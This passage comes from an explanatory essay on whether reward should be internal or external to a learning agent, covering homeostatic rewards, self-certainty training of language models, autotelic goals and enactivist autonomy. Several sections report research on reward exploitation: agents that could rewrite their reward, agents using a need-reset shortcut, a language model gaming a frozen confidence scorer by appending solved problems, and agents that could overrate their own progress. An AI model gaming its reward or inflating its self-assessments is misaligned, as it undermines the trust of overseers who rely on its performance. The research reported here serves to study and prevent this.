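The counterfactual agent avoids these problems because its actions can't change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that has to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent instead has to maximize what the person would have written had it never been switched on, it can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what the person would have written. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism similarly relies on separating a quantity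 from the evidence for it.

The drawback is that the designer has to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A designer who keeps the option of correcting the reward function later therefore also gives the agent a reason to influence the correction.

### Resetting a need

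An agent can also leave its reward function alone and change the state that the function reads. Metoyer tested this with the searched rewards described earlier. The agent moves around small grid puzzles and has one need for each of the four kinds of event that those rewards cover: seeing something new, picking something up, dropping something, and operating a door or box. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. The reward is a form of homeostatic reward with a set point of 0 for every need:

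$$h_{t+1} = \text{clip}(h_t + g - s \odot e_t,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad r_t = \sum_k w_k h_{k,t}^2 - \sum_k w_k h_{k,t+1}^2$$

- $h_t$ is the list of the four needs, and $h_{k,t}$ is one of them.
- $g$ is how fast each need grows.
- $e_t$ shows which of the four events has just happened, and $s$ is how much each event relieves its need. The symbol $\odot$ means that each need is multiplied separately.
- "Clip" keeps every need between 0 and 1.
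- $w_k$ is the weight of a need.

The agent learned from the sum of this reward and the puzzle's own reward. Each candidate reward has 12 numbers, which set a growth rate, a relief and a weight for each need. Metoyer tried 120 candidates from an evolutionary search and 120 random ones. He trained an agent three times with each candidate on each of two puzzles, which took 1,440 runs, and retesting the six finalists took another 120.

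In the reward that the evolutionary search selected, the weight for picking things up is 0.632, and a single pickup reduces the need to zero, so the first pickup earns $0.632 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.16$. The need never rises again, so later pickups in the same episode earn nothing. The same is true of dropping things and operating doors or boxes.

On a third puzzle that the search had not used, these were the results over 20 runs with each reward. The learning score is the agent's average success rate over the whole of training:

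| Reward added to the puzzle's own | Learning score | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 |
| Standard novelty reward | 0.064 | 0 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 |
| Best from evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 |
| Designed by hand | 0.768 | 20 |

The hand-designed reward already singled out the right door, whereas the searched reward could go to the wrong door, leaving none for the right one. Metoyer suggests this difference as a possible explanation but didn't test it. On one of the two search puzzles, the hand-designed reward responded to any pickup or door and scored 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the searched reward.

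Metoyer then retrained agents on the other search puzzle with an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and 4 of 20 runs solved the puzzle, down from all 20. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286 on the same puzzle, so adding a reward that the agent could reset was apparently worse than adding none.

The formula shows why the reset is harmful. Pressing it at the start gives the agent about 0.64, the most that this added reward can provide in an episode. Three of the needs are then empty and don't grow back, so picking up the key brings no extra reward, and the added reward no longer guides the agent towards the solution.

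The reset raised the agents' added reward only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. An agent could also have earned both rewards by pressing the reset once and then solving the puzzle. Near the end of training, the agents pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. So the collapse looks more like a failure to learn the puzzle than a preference for the reset.

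Metoyer publicly registered the prediction of a collapse before running the test, which makes the result more convincing. But the reset test covered only one puzzle, one learning algorithm and one searched reward, and the claim that the searched reward transfers depends on a single unfamiliar puzzle.

The agents were vulnerable because the reset let them satisfy their needs without anything happening in the puzzle. A reward that depends on the agent's own state does not by itself create this vulnerability. A rat also changes the state its reward depends on when it eats, but it needs food to do so. The search environments had no action like the reset, so the search could not reject rewards that were vulnerable to it. Metoyer recommends that search environments include any shortcuts designers can foresee.

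### Rewarding a language model for being sure

A language model can also earn reward for its own confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that uses no correct answers. At each step, a language model gives every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary a probability. Intuitor scores an answer by how far these probabilities are from being equal:

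$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \ln\big(|\mathcal{V}|\, p_i(j)\big)$$

- $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is its size.
- $p_i(j)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ at step $i$.

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a step scores 0 when the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The score rises to 0.51 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

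The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Zhao and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on correct answers, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 7,500 math problems. These are the percentages of test questions it got right:

| Training reward | School math | Harder math | Writing code | Reasoning about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
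| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Confidence did almost as well as correct answers in math and better in programming, which neither version had trained on.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a changing scorer prevents such exploitation. The comparison at least shows that a reward can be exploited even when the learner can't change the scorer.

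Later studies found that a changing scorer also fails if training continues long enough. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on three measures of confidence. Most untuned models improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, sometimes ending below where they started. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better. Models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

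A model's confidence can rise while its accuracy falls. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor on the model Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on new problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In one example from late in training, the model had to list divisors. It worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list. Checking the list repeatedly made the model more confident without correcting the mistake.

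### Why it helps at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapse as *sharpening*, which makes a model's existing preferences stronger. They analyzed a related method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, one round of training can raise it to at most

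$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training holds the model close to its previous behavior. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a majority answer can rise from 0.6 to 0.80 in one round and 0.92 in the next, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1. Sharpening therefore helps when the model's preferred answers are usually right. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a measure of confidence as the reward, its top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases.

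They found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. A model trained on 32 problems, nearly all of which it initially got wrong, became more certain of its wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests.

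*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of size. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no problems and leans towards "yes" on half of them. By chance, "yes" may get slightly more reward in one batch. Anything in the network that affects only one problem gets a thousandth of the training signal, but a general bias towards "yes" gets a signal from every problem at once. With many problems, this bias can take over before the individual answers settle, and the model ends up saying "yes" to everything. Every answer then matches the majority answer, so the model gets full reward.

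In Ding's simplest model, doubling the strength of the bias that the problems share cuts the number of problems needed for a collapse to roughly a quarter. No collapse occurs if the model samples three answers per problem and initially gives its preferred answer to each problem a probability of at least 79%. In a small neural network, removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory's numerical predictions for the network were less accurate, and the network collapsed more often than predicted.

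### Keeping a self-generated reward useful

Lu and colleagues made confidence a better guide by comparing answers more strictly. Their method sorts the tokens in each answer by confidence and divides the ranking into ten windows, which may overlap. One answer beats another only if it is more confident in at least eight windows, and it gets a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers. Very short answers don't take part. These are average percentages across 12 math and science tests:

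| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.68 | 24.02 | 39.18 |
| Average confidence (Intuitor) | 24.91 | 34.48 | 43.46 |
| Strict comparison | 26.17 | 39.19 | 45.29 |
| Correct answers | 27.55 | 36.09 | 43.81 |

The comparison even favored Intuitor, because Lu and colleagues used its most accurate version from training but the final version of their own method. Strict comparison also beat training on correct answers for two of the three models. However, these models were small, and a further set of runs, which trained on test questions without their answers, lasted only 80 steps. It's too early to say whether the method prevents collapse or only postpones it.

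He and colleagues think that rewards with an external check are more promising, because a program that runs code or checks a proof doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. In one experiment, a model checked its own solutions to a puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. After about 200 steps, it began to exploit its own checking, and the reward became less accurate. The accuracy then recovered, and the model's real performance rose throughout. Because the model did the checking, this reward was as internal as one based on its confidence. But whether the numbers reach the target doesn't depend on how confident the model is, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

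Agents can also combine their own judgment with an outside result. In *RetroAgent* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a language model estimate, after each attempt at a task, how much of the task it had completed. The agent got an extra reward of

$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(\phi - \Phi,\ 0)$$

where $\phi$ is its own estimate and $\Phi$ is the best average success rate it has actually achieved on that task so far. If that rate is 0.4 and the agent judges an attempt to be 70% complete, it gets 0.3 in addition to the task's own reward. As its real success rate rises, a given estimate earns less.

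An agent could get more reward by overrating its own progress. One version of the system therefore also trains the agent's judgment by rewarding it for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded. This rewards accuracy rather than high estimates, but it checks only the prediction of success, not the estimate of progress. The system outperformed training on task rewards alone in all four environments tested, including a simulated online shop.

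### Agents that set their own goals

*Autotelic* agents choose their own goals, and each goal brings a reward function with it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, took the word from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot with a block, $z_g$ might be a position on the table, and $R_g$ might give 1 when the block is there and 0 otherwise. A single general function can cover every position, so the robot gets a new reward function by choosing a new position. In ordinary training with many goals, an engineer supplies the goals and the reward functions, whereas an autotelic agent generates its own goals and measures its own success.

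This definition lets the robot choose the block's current position as its goal. It would then get a reward of 1 at every step for doing nothing, like the agent that writes its own reward. Autotelic agents avoid this in two ways. While the robot is pursuing a goal, its reward depends on where the block is, which it can't change just by deciding to. The designers also add a rule for choosing among goals, such as preferring those that suit the agent's current abilities.

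In R-Zero, one language model invents problems and another solves them. The inventor gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, so it gains little from trivial or hopeless problems. But R-Zero rewards the solver for agreeing with its own majority answer, which can reinforce mistakes. Absolute Zero invents programming problems and checks the solutions by running them, so its reward depends on what the code does.

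A rule based on difficulty can't distinguish an interesting goal from a pointless one of the same difficulty. People often set themselves goals that no such rule would suggest. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space in a supermarket parking lot. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied how people invent goals like this. They showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to make up a game for one player. They then translated each of the 98 resulting games into a short program that calculates a score from a record of what a player did. A program might give a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug into the bin.

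This makes a goal a reward function that someone can read, run and modify. Davidson and colleagues built a system that invents new games by changing and recombining such programs. It judges each game $g$ with a fitness function,

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

where $\phi(g)$ is a list of 89 features of the program, such as its size and whether its parts fit together, and $\theta$ contains their weights. To set the weights, the researchers trained the function to score the human games above randomly damaged copies of them. The system also had to find games of many different types, so that it wouldn't settle on one good game and its near-copies.

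A second group of 100 people rated a selection of the games without knowing who or what had made them. When the system's games were of the same general type as human ones, their ratings didn't differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters found games of types that no person had made less human-like and harder to understand. One of these mixed throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason. The system can produce new goals, but people's games still provide the standard for a good one, much as a fitness function does in the optimal reward problem. The study doesn't train an agent to pursue the goals.

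Language models have made it easier to create goals together with their reward functions, and *HERAKLES* (2025) cites several recent systems that do this. HERAKLES itself assumes the goals are already available and addresses how to keep them learnable as they become more complex. Its language model breaks each goal into smaller ones, and a second, simpler network takes over the skills the agent has mastered. The language model can then treat each of those skills as a single step in a harder goal.

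The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) receives prompts and feedback from a user but chooses its own next task. Its goals must still fit its design and its system prompt, the standing instructions it works under, even when those instructions are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". The agent can decide that writing a story would serve this purpose better than tidying its files, but whoever wrote the prompt chose the purpose.

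## Who sets the agent's ends under each view?

If reward is part of the environment, the agent chooses only the means, and its ends are given as part of the problem. If reward belongs to the organism, so do the ends, though evolution or a designer may have put them there. The soda-can robot's learner decides when to search and when to recharge, but its designer has already decided that cans are worth collecting. On Goldberg's view, wanting cans is part of the robot, so collecting them counts as the robot's goal even though the robot didn't choose it.

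If the ends are inside the organism, they can differ from its maker's. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which are what someone selected or designed it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. In the Boxes experiment, for example, the researchers valued opening boxes only as a means to food, but the best reward function made opening them rewarding in itself.

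Most AI systems today get their ends from people. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless car, which plans its own route to a destination the passenger chose. They don't think agency has to work like this, because humans and other natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans.

### The case for internal reward

Jordan Ott argues most directly that autonomy requires internal reward. In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott writes that to build intelligent agents with autonomy, "we must move away from externally specified goals". An external reward fixes the value of each stimulus in advance, and the agent can't change that value. Ott suspects that such an agent learns which stimuli lead to reward without learning much about causes.

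Ott wants machines that can assess a stimulus and assign an "arbitrary" reward to it, as soccer fans do. People have little control over low-level rewards such as the taste of food or the pain of touching a hot pan. But nothing in human anatomy makes it rewarding to see a ball cross a line, so fans must produce that reward themselves.

"Arbitrary" is too strong, because an agent that can set its own reward has nothing left to learn. Soccer fans can't set their own reward either, since they can't decide to enjoy a defeat.

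In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) starts from the practical difficulty of writing reward functions by hand for the real world. People write them for environments they have also built, but nobody programs the real world, and an agent that needed a new handwritten reward function for every situation there would be of little use. Even in games, writing a reward function takes many attempts. When Sony's researchers rewarded a racing program only for its progress around the track, it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

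If the agent evaluates the changing world for itself, whoever builds the environment no longer has to design a reward. But researchers can't fairly compare agents that each have their own standard of success. Mathewson thinks evolution might produce such internal rewards, though slowly, but asks where the agents' basic motivations would come from. He concludes that rewards will keep coming from humans, so the paper supports internal reward more as a way to save labor than as a route to autonomy.

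In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) want agents prepared for tasks nobody has foreseen. They call intrinsic motivation a "band-aid fix" because a reward for novelty still directs the agent towards whatever its current environment contains. They propose rewarding an agent for control over its own knowledge. In the video game *Minecraft*, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build a perfect wooden fortress, which is no help in a desert. An agent that has collected building techniques can make a new shelter from whatever is there.

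The measure is called representational empowerment:

$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max_{\omega}\, I(Z'; \omega \mid Z), \qquad I(Z'; \omega \mid Z) = H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid Z, \omega)$$

- $Z$ is the agent's library of knowledge, such as a set of short programs for playing melodies.
- $\omega$ is a series of changes to the library, such as combining two programs.
- $Z'$ is the library that results.
- $I$ is the information that the changes carry about the result.
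- $H(Z' \mid Z)$ measures how varied the possible results are.
- $H(Z' \mid Z, \omega)$ measures how uncertain the result remains once we know which changes the agent made.

If there are eight possible changes and each reliably produces a different library, the empowerment is $3 - 0 = 3$ bits. If every change instead produced one of the eight libraries at random, the empowerment would be $3 - 3 = 0$ bits. Empowerment is therefore higher for knowledge that the agent can change in many ways with predictable results.

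This bases the agent's reward on its own knowledge, which goes further than putting a critic inside a robot. But Zhou and colleagues chose the measure, and the agent can't decide that some other use of its knowledge matters more. The part of the agent that carries out tasks still maximizes an external reward, which in their music example depends on how closely the agent's melody matches a target melody.

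### Does it matter where the reward function came from?

A skeptic can reply that a programmer or evolution supplies the reward whether it is internal or external. Ott's agent would assess stimuli with abilities its designers gave it, and evolution shaped the brains of soccer fans. On this view, moving the reward inside the agent changes where its ends are located, but not who set them.

The reply is right about where ends come from. But if it means that no end with an outside origin can be an agent's own, then nobody has ends of their own, because no creature chooses its first motives. We then couldn't distinguish a person who acts from conviction from one who only follows orders. If that distinction is real, it must depend on something other than where a person's motives ultimately came from.

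Here are four conditions that might make an end an organism's own:

1. The organism computes the reward signal inside itself.
2. The signal depends on the organism's own condition.
3. Outsiders can't alter the reward function at will.
4. The organism can assess its reward function and revise it.

The table applies them to four cases. The game-playing program is DQN, which learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward.

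| | DQN | Boxes agent | Rat | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the signal inside itself | Yes, counting the whole computer | Yes, counting the whole program | Yes | Yes |
| Signal depends on its own condition | No | Yes, on simulated hunger | Yes | Yes |
| Safe from alteration at will | No | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Can assess and revise the function | No | No | No | To some extent |

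The first condition doesn't distinguish between the four cases. All of them meet it if we count the whole organism as the agent, and all of them fail it if we count only the learning agent, because the critic is then outside. Either boundary can be reasonable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which counts as part of the person in some activities but not others. As long as we draw the boundary the same way in every case, where the reward is computed can't explain why a rat's ends seem more its own than DQN's.

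For DQN, the second condition is decisive. If a manufacturer sealed the program into a toy that nobody could reprogram, it would meet the third condition as well as the first. Scoring points still wouldn't seem to be the toy's own end, because the points would be worth the same whatever state the toy was in.

The Boxes agent meets the second condition, since its reward depends on whether it is hungry. But a programmer can meet this condition just by adding a variable and calling it hunger. The third condition counts against this agent, because the researchers could have made it prefer hunger to food by editing a few numbers.

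Researchers can't do this to a rat so easily. The salt and hunger experiments changed only the information that the animals' reward functions use. The second and third conditions together therefore support calling food the rat's own end, at least in a modest sense, although the rat can't consider whether food is worth wanting.

Adults can ask such questions, and for them the fourth condition matters most. A smoker who wants to quit may still have cravings. The craving arises inside the smoker and depends on how much nicotine is in the body, and nobody else can switch it off at will, so it meets the first three conditions. Yet after assessing both the craving and the wish to quit, the smoker may reject the craving and endorse only the wish.

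The fourth condition needs a limit for the same reason that Ott's "arbitrary" rewards do. Revision must be constrained by something the agent can't change at will, such as evidence or its other ends. The forum post *free agents* proposes an agent whose designer chooses its initial way of evaluating things, which the agent then updates by reasoning. A commenter objects that the starting point may matter more than the reasoning. The commenter recalls that people have tried to teach sociopaths to care about others, and that some of the sociopaths used what they learned to manipulate people better.

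It is also unclear whether people revise their reward functions at all. A former smoker may still find nicotine rewarding and have learned only that other things matter more. If so, the smoker has changed a value estimate or a policy but not the primary reward.

### Learning and goals

An agent may have a goal without being able to revise it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) compares DQN with AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs. AlexNet got the correct label after each attempt, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN got only the change in the score, and its moves affected what happened next in the game. It therefore had to learn that a move scoring nothing now may make a high score possible later.

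Butlin calls a learning process like DQN's "sensitive to instrumental value" because it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. On Butlin's account, a system is an agent, and has goals, if and only if it selects some of its outputs because of a process of this kind that includes learning. DQN qualifies, but AlexNet doesn't. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

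On this account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. Suppose engineers trained a second program by showing it DQN's move for each screen. It might play identically, but it wouldn't be an agent, because it wouldn't have learned from the consequences of its own moves. DQN remains an agent even after its training stops.

Butlin bases this on an idea from the philosophy of biology. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favored hearts that did so, so a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning. Learning also preserves features because of their effects, so it can create standards of success too. A heart has a function but no goal of its own, whereas DQN's learning gives the whole system a goal by which we can judge each move.

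The origin of the reward function hardly matters in Butlin's account. Butlin attributes goals to DQN even though its designers chose its reward. Butlin does require that the capacity to learn come from either natural selection or design.

Designers matter more when they supply the means than when they set the end. Butlin takes the requirement that an agent be able to learn from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and notes Daniel Dennett's objection that evolution or design might do as well. One reply is that a thermostat would then count as an agent, even though its designers worked out in advance what it should do when the room gets cold. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from its designers' knowledge, but admits that this doesn't fully justify requiring learning. On this view, a designer may set the end as long as the system learns how to reach it, which is the same division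 of work as in the textbook.

This is a plausible account of what it takes to have a goal, but having a goal differs from setting one. DQN has goals in Butlin's sense even though it fails the second, third and fourth conditions.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model to look ahead can act for reasons, which is a more demanding kind of agency. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin argued in 2024 that desires also require a process that tends to make an agent's goals fit together, for example by leading it to revise goals that conflict. The slides describe a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents but doubts that they have desires,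 because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. How an agent gets its goals therefore matters more for desire than for agency.

### Responsibility for ends the agent didn't choose

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether a reinforcement learning agent can deserve praise, blame or punishment. If an agent's reward function favors cheese over grapes, the agent may still choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't yet know where the cheese is. But once its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese.

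Suppose the reward function favors harming people over helping them. The agent can't knowingly and competently choose to help. It also can't learn to want to help, because learning only improves its choices by the standard of the reward function it already has. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't truly responsible for the harm it does, and calls this view "RL incompatibilism".

Sripada considers several ways to rescue the agent's responsibility and rejects all of them:

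- **A more complex world** gives the agent more to choose from, but the reward function still determines which choice is best.
- **Randomness** makes the agent less predictable. If it sometimes helps people by chance, that is no more to its credit than a lucky mistake.
- **A higher-order reward function** could let the agent choose among several lower ones, but the agent didn't choose the higher-order function and can't revise it.
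- **Moral reasoning** could lead an agent to give up deception if its reward is for doing whatever morality requires. Another agent might get its reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require. It could follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on it.

Another reply compares rewards to beliefs. Two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is fair will end up agreeing if they see enough tosses, provided that neither was completely certain. Agents with different reward functions might likewise end up with the same, correct aims. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond instead to value estimates, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and seeing more tosses doesn't change that rule. An agent rewarded for cheese and one rewarded for grapes can learn the same facts about a maze and still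 go in different directions.

This argument has to allow for people coming to care about things no one is born caring about. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. People have an innate basis for attachment, which here includes enjoying time with a father and friends and enjoying displays of athletic skill. These experiences make the team rewarding in itself. Only the innate basis has to be fixed in advance, so Ott's soccer fans could acquire new rewards without writing their own reward functions.

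Sripada's argument depends on the agent starting with a reward function that it can't revise by learning, whether a designer or biology fixed that function. Sripada presents the argument as having an advantage over older arguments against moral responsibility, because it doesn't assume determinism. It also doesn't use Galen Strawson's premise that people are responsible for acting on a desire only if they are responsible for having it. But the argument probably appeals to people partly because of the same idea, since otherwise it is hard to see why an unchosen reward function should excuse anyone.

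The word "can't" can also mean either lacking the ability to do something or lacking the motive. The agent that harms people may be able to help them but have no motive to, and we often blame people for lacking that motive. A very kind person may be unable to knowingly choose cruelty, and most of us would still praise that person's kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* says, as a first approximation, that responsibility depends on whether a person has certain powers and capacities and has exercised them. If those include understanding moral reasons and acting on them, an agent that didn't choose its reward function might still be responsible.

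Sripada could reply that a cruel person might have learned to care about others, while the agent never could. That difference would be real only if people can revise their ends in a way that reinforcement learning agents can't. Sripada leaves open whether humans are reinforcement learning agents, so the argument applies more clearly to machines built as such agents than to people.

### Evolution and design

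Butlin and Sripada both treat evolution and design as equivalent sources of an agent's ends. A good reason to distinguish them is that a designer has purposes and evolution has none. The soda-can robot wants cans because its owner does, while a rat's hunger doesn't carry out anyone's wishes. But if a laboratory built a rat identical to an ordinary one, nerve for nerve, both rats would get hungry, learn and resist interference in the same way, and it's hard to see why the built rat's hunger would be any less its own. The slides on language agents describe a test from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, by which a marionette has no mind of its own because the puppeteer's beliefs about its movements explain everything it does. A designer who only sets a reward function doesn't control each action in this way. The designer's purposes therefore seem to threaten an agent's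 ownership of its ends mainly when the designer keeps the power to change those ends. Origin can still affect what the ends are. Chai and Railton point out that natural selection favored social emotions in humans, while AI systems have no such inheritance.

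## Would a reward produced inside a machine make it autonomous in the biological sense?

According to enactivism, a machine that produces its own reward signals wouldn't be autonomous in the biological sense, because it still doesn't produce itself. Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that treats the mind as something a living body does as it interacts with the world. It goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. The four conditions in the previous section concern an organism's reward function, whereas enactivists start from what keeps the organism in existence.

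### Systems that produce themselves

Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the 1970s. Their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* describes living things as autonomous systems that construct themselves. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, the metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away.

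An *allopoietic* system produces something other than itself. A car factory produces cars, and the soda-can robot produces an office without cans. Moving the critic into the robot doesn't make the robot autopoietic, because the critic only produces a number, which doesn't repair the robot's arm or build a new critic.

*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) traces the biological idea of autonomy back to Kant. In Kant's account, the parts of both a watch and a tree serve one another, but only the tree's parts also produce one another.

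Keeping a bodily variable steady isn't enough for autopoiesis either. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis requires self-production and an inherent instability. An agent with homeostatic reward may keep its simulated glucose near the set point, but it doesn't build or maintain the mechanism that regulates the glucose.

Varela later defined autonomy more broadly, as a property of any system whose processes depend on one another to continue and together form a recognizable unit. The immune system and the nervous system can qualify, even though neither is a self-producing cell. This definition matters for robots because it has no chemical requirement.

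### Why self-production is supposed to create norms

The original theory of autopoiesis didn't include a theory of purpose. *Living systems* finds that this theory differs from enactivism on whether living things have purposes. Maturana thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of an organism. Enactivists follow a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, which attributes purposes to the organism itself.

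The enactive argument draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going in order to exist. Some events help it keep going and others get in the way, so things can go well or badly for the organism even if nobody is watching. *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007; published as a book chapter in 2010) defines the value of a situation in these terms, as how much it helps or harms a process that sustains itself, could fail, and makes something a distinct individual.

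Survival alone is a crude norm, because it makes every event that doesn't kill the organism equally good. In 2005, Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and acts to move away from it. For example, suppose two cells die when their energy reaches 0, and both are at 2 and falling. The first is still alive but does nothing in response to the fall, while the second adapts by slowing its metabolism or moving towards food.

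A bacterium that swims towards sugar is adaptive in this way, and Di Paolo and colleagues count it as a minimal agent because it acts on its relation to its surroundings. It will also swim towards saccharin, which doesn't feed it, so a living thing can be wrong about what is good for it.

A candle flame shows why enactivists need more than the possibility of ending to explain why something is good or bad for a system. The flame's heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and the flame goes out if this stops. But few people would say that a draft is bad *for the flame*. An enactivist can reply that a flame doesn't build a boundary or adjust its behavior as it gets close to going out.

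But someone could still accept that a cell does both and deny that anything matters to it. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

### The argument against value modules

Some theories of the brain include a *value system*, a group of neurons that evolution has specified in advance and that produces reinforcement signals. A value system for reaching, for example, becomes active when the hand gets close to its target. A value system is much the same as the critic in Barto's organism diagram.

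Enactivists object to using such a component to explain where values come from. Di Paolo argued in 2003 that a robot can care about what it is doing only in a figurative sense. Together with the later papers, this suggests the following argument:

1. A value module turns certain inputs into a signal that changes how a system behaves.
2. The signal can mark events as good or bad *for the system* only if those events affect whether the system continues to exist.
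3. A robot continues to exist whether its signal is high or low.
4. Therefore, a robot's signal marks events as good or bad only for its designer or for an observer.
5. Putting the module inside the robot's casing doesn't change premises 1 to 3.
6. Therefore, an internal reward doesn't give a robot ends of its own.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot by Domenico Parisi that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. They argue that these inputs only complicate the path from the robot's sensors to its motors, and that the designer chose the labels. The robot would have behaved identically if Parisi had called the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. But a rat's hunger neurons would also work just as well if neuroscientists had never named them, so what matters in both cases is what the signal is connected to.

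The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Di Paolo and colleagues support it by imagining a mutation in the genes that supposedly code for "food is good". If a module alone created values, a mutation could create the value "poison is good", and poison would then have positive value for an animal it was killing. They find this absurd. What is good for an organism depends on what kind of system the whole organism is, so poison could become good only if the organism changed so much that it thrived on poison. Something similar happens when a patient takes increasing doses of a drug until the body can't survive without it.

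This is convincing about what is good for an organism, but reinforcement learning theory uses reward to explain what an organism learns to *seek*. A mutant rat might well seek poison, like the earlier rat whose critic rewarded eating sand. It makes sense to say that such a rat wants something that is bad for it. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if "good for the system" means good for its survival, but much less plausible as a condition for having wants or goals.

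Di Paolo and colleagues also mention devices that turn a camera image into a pattern of touches on the skin. Blind people can learn to perceive visually with them, and no built-in module could have assigned a visual meaning to tickling. But a learner with a fixed reward could learn this meaning, because a touch that predicts an obstacle gains value in the same way as the left turn that leads to the cheese. The example counts against a theory in which evolution fixes the meaning of every stimulus, but temporal-difference learning doesn't assume that.

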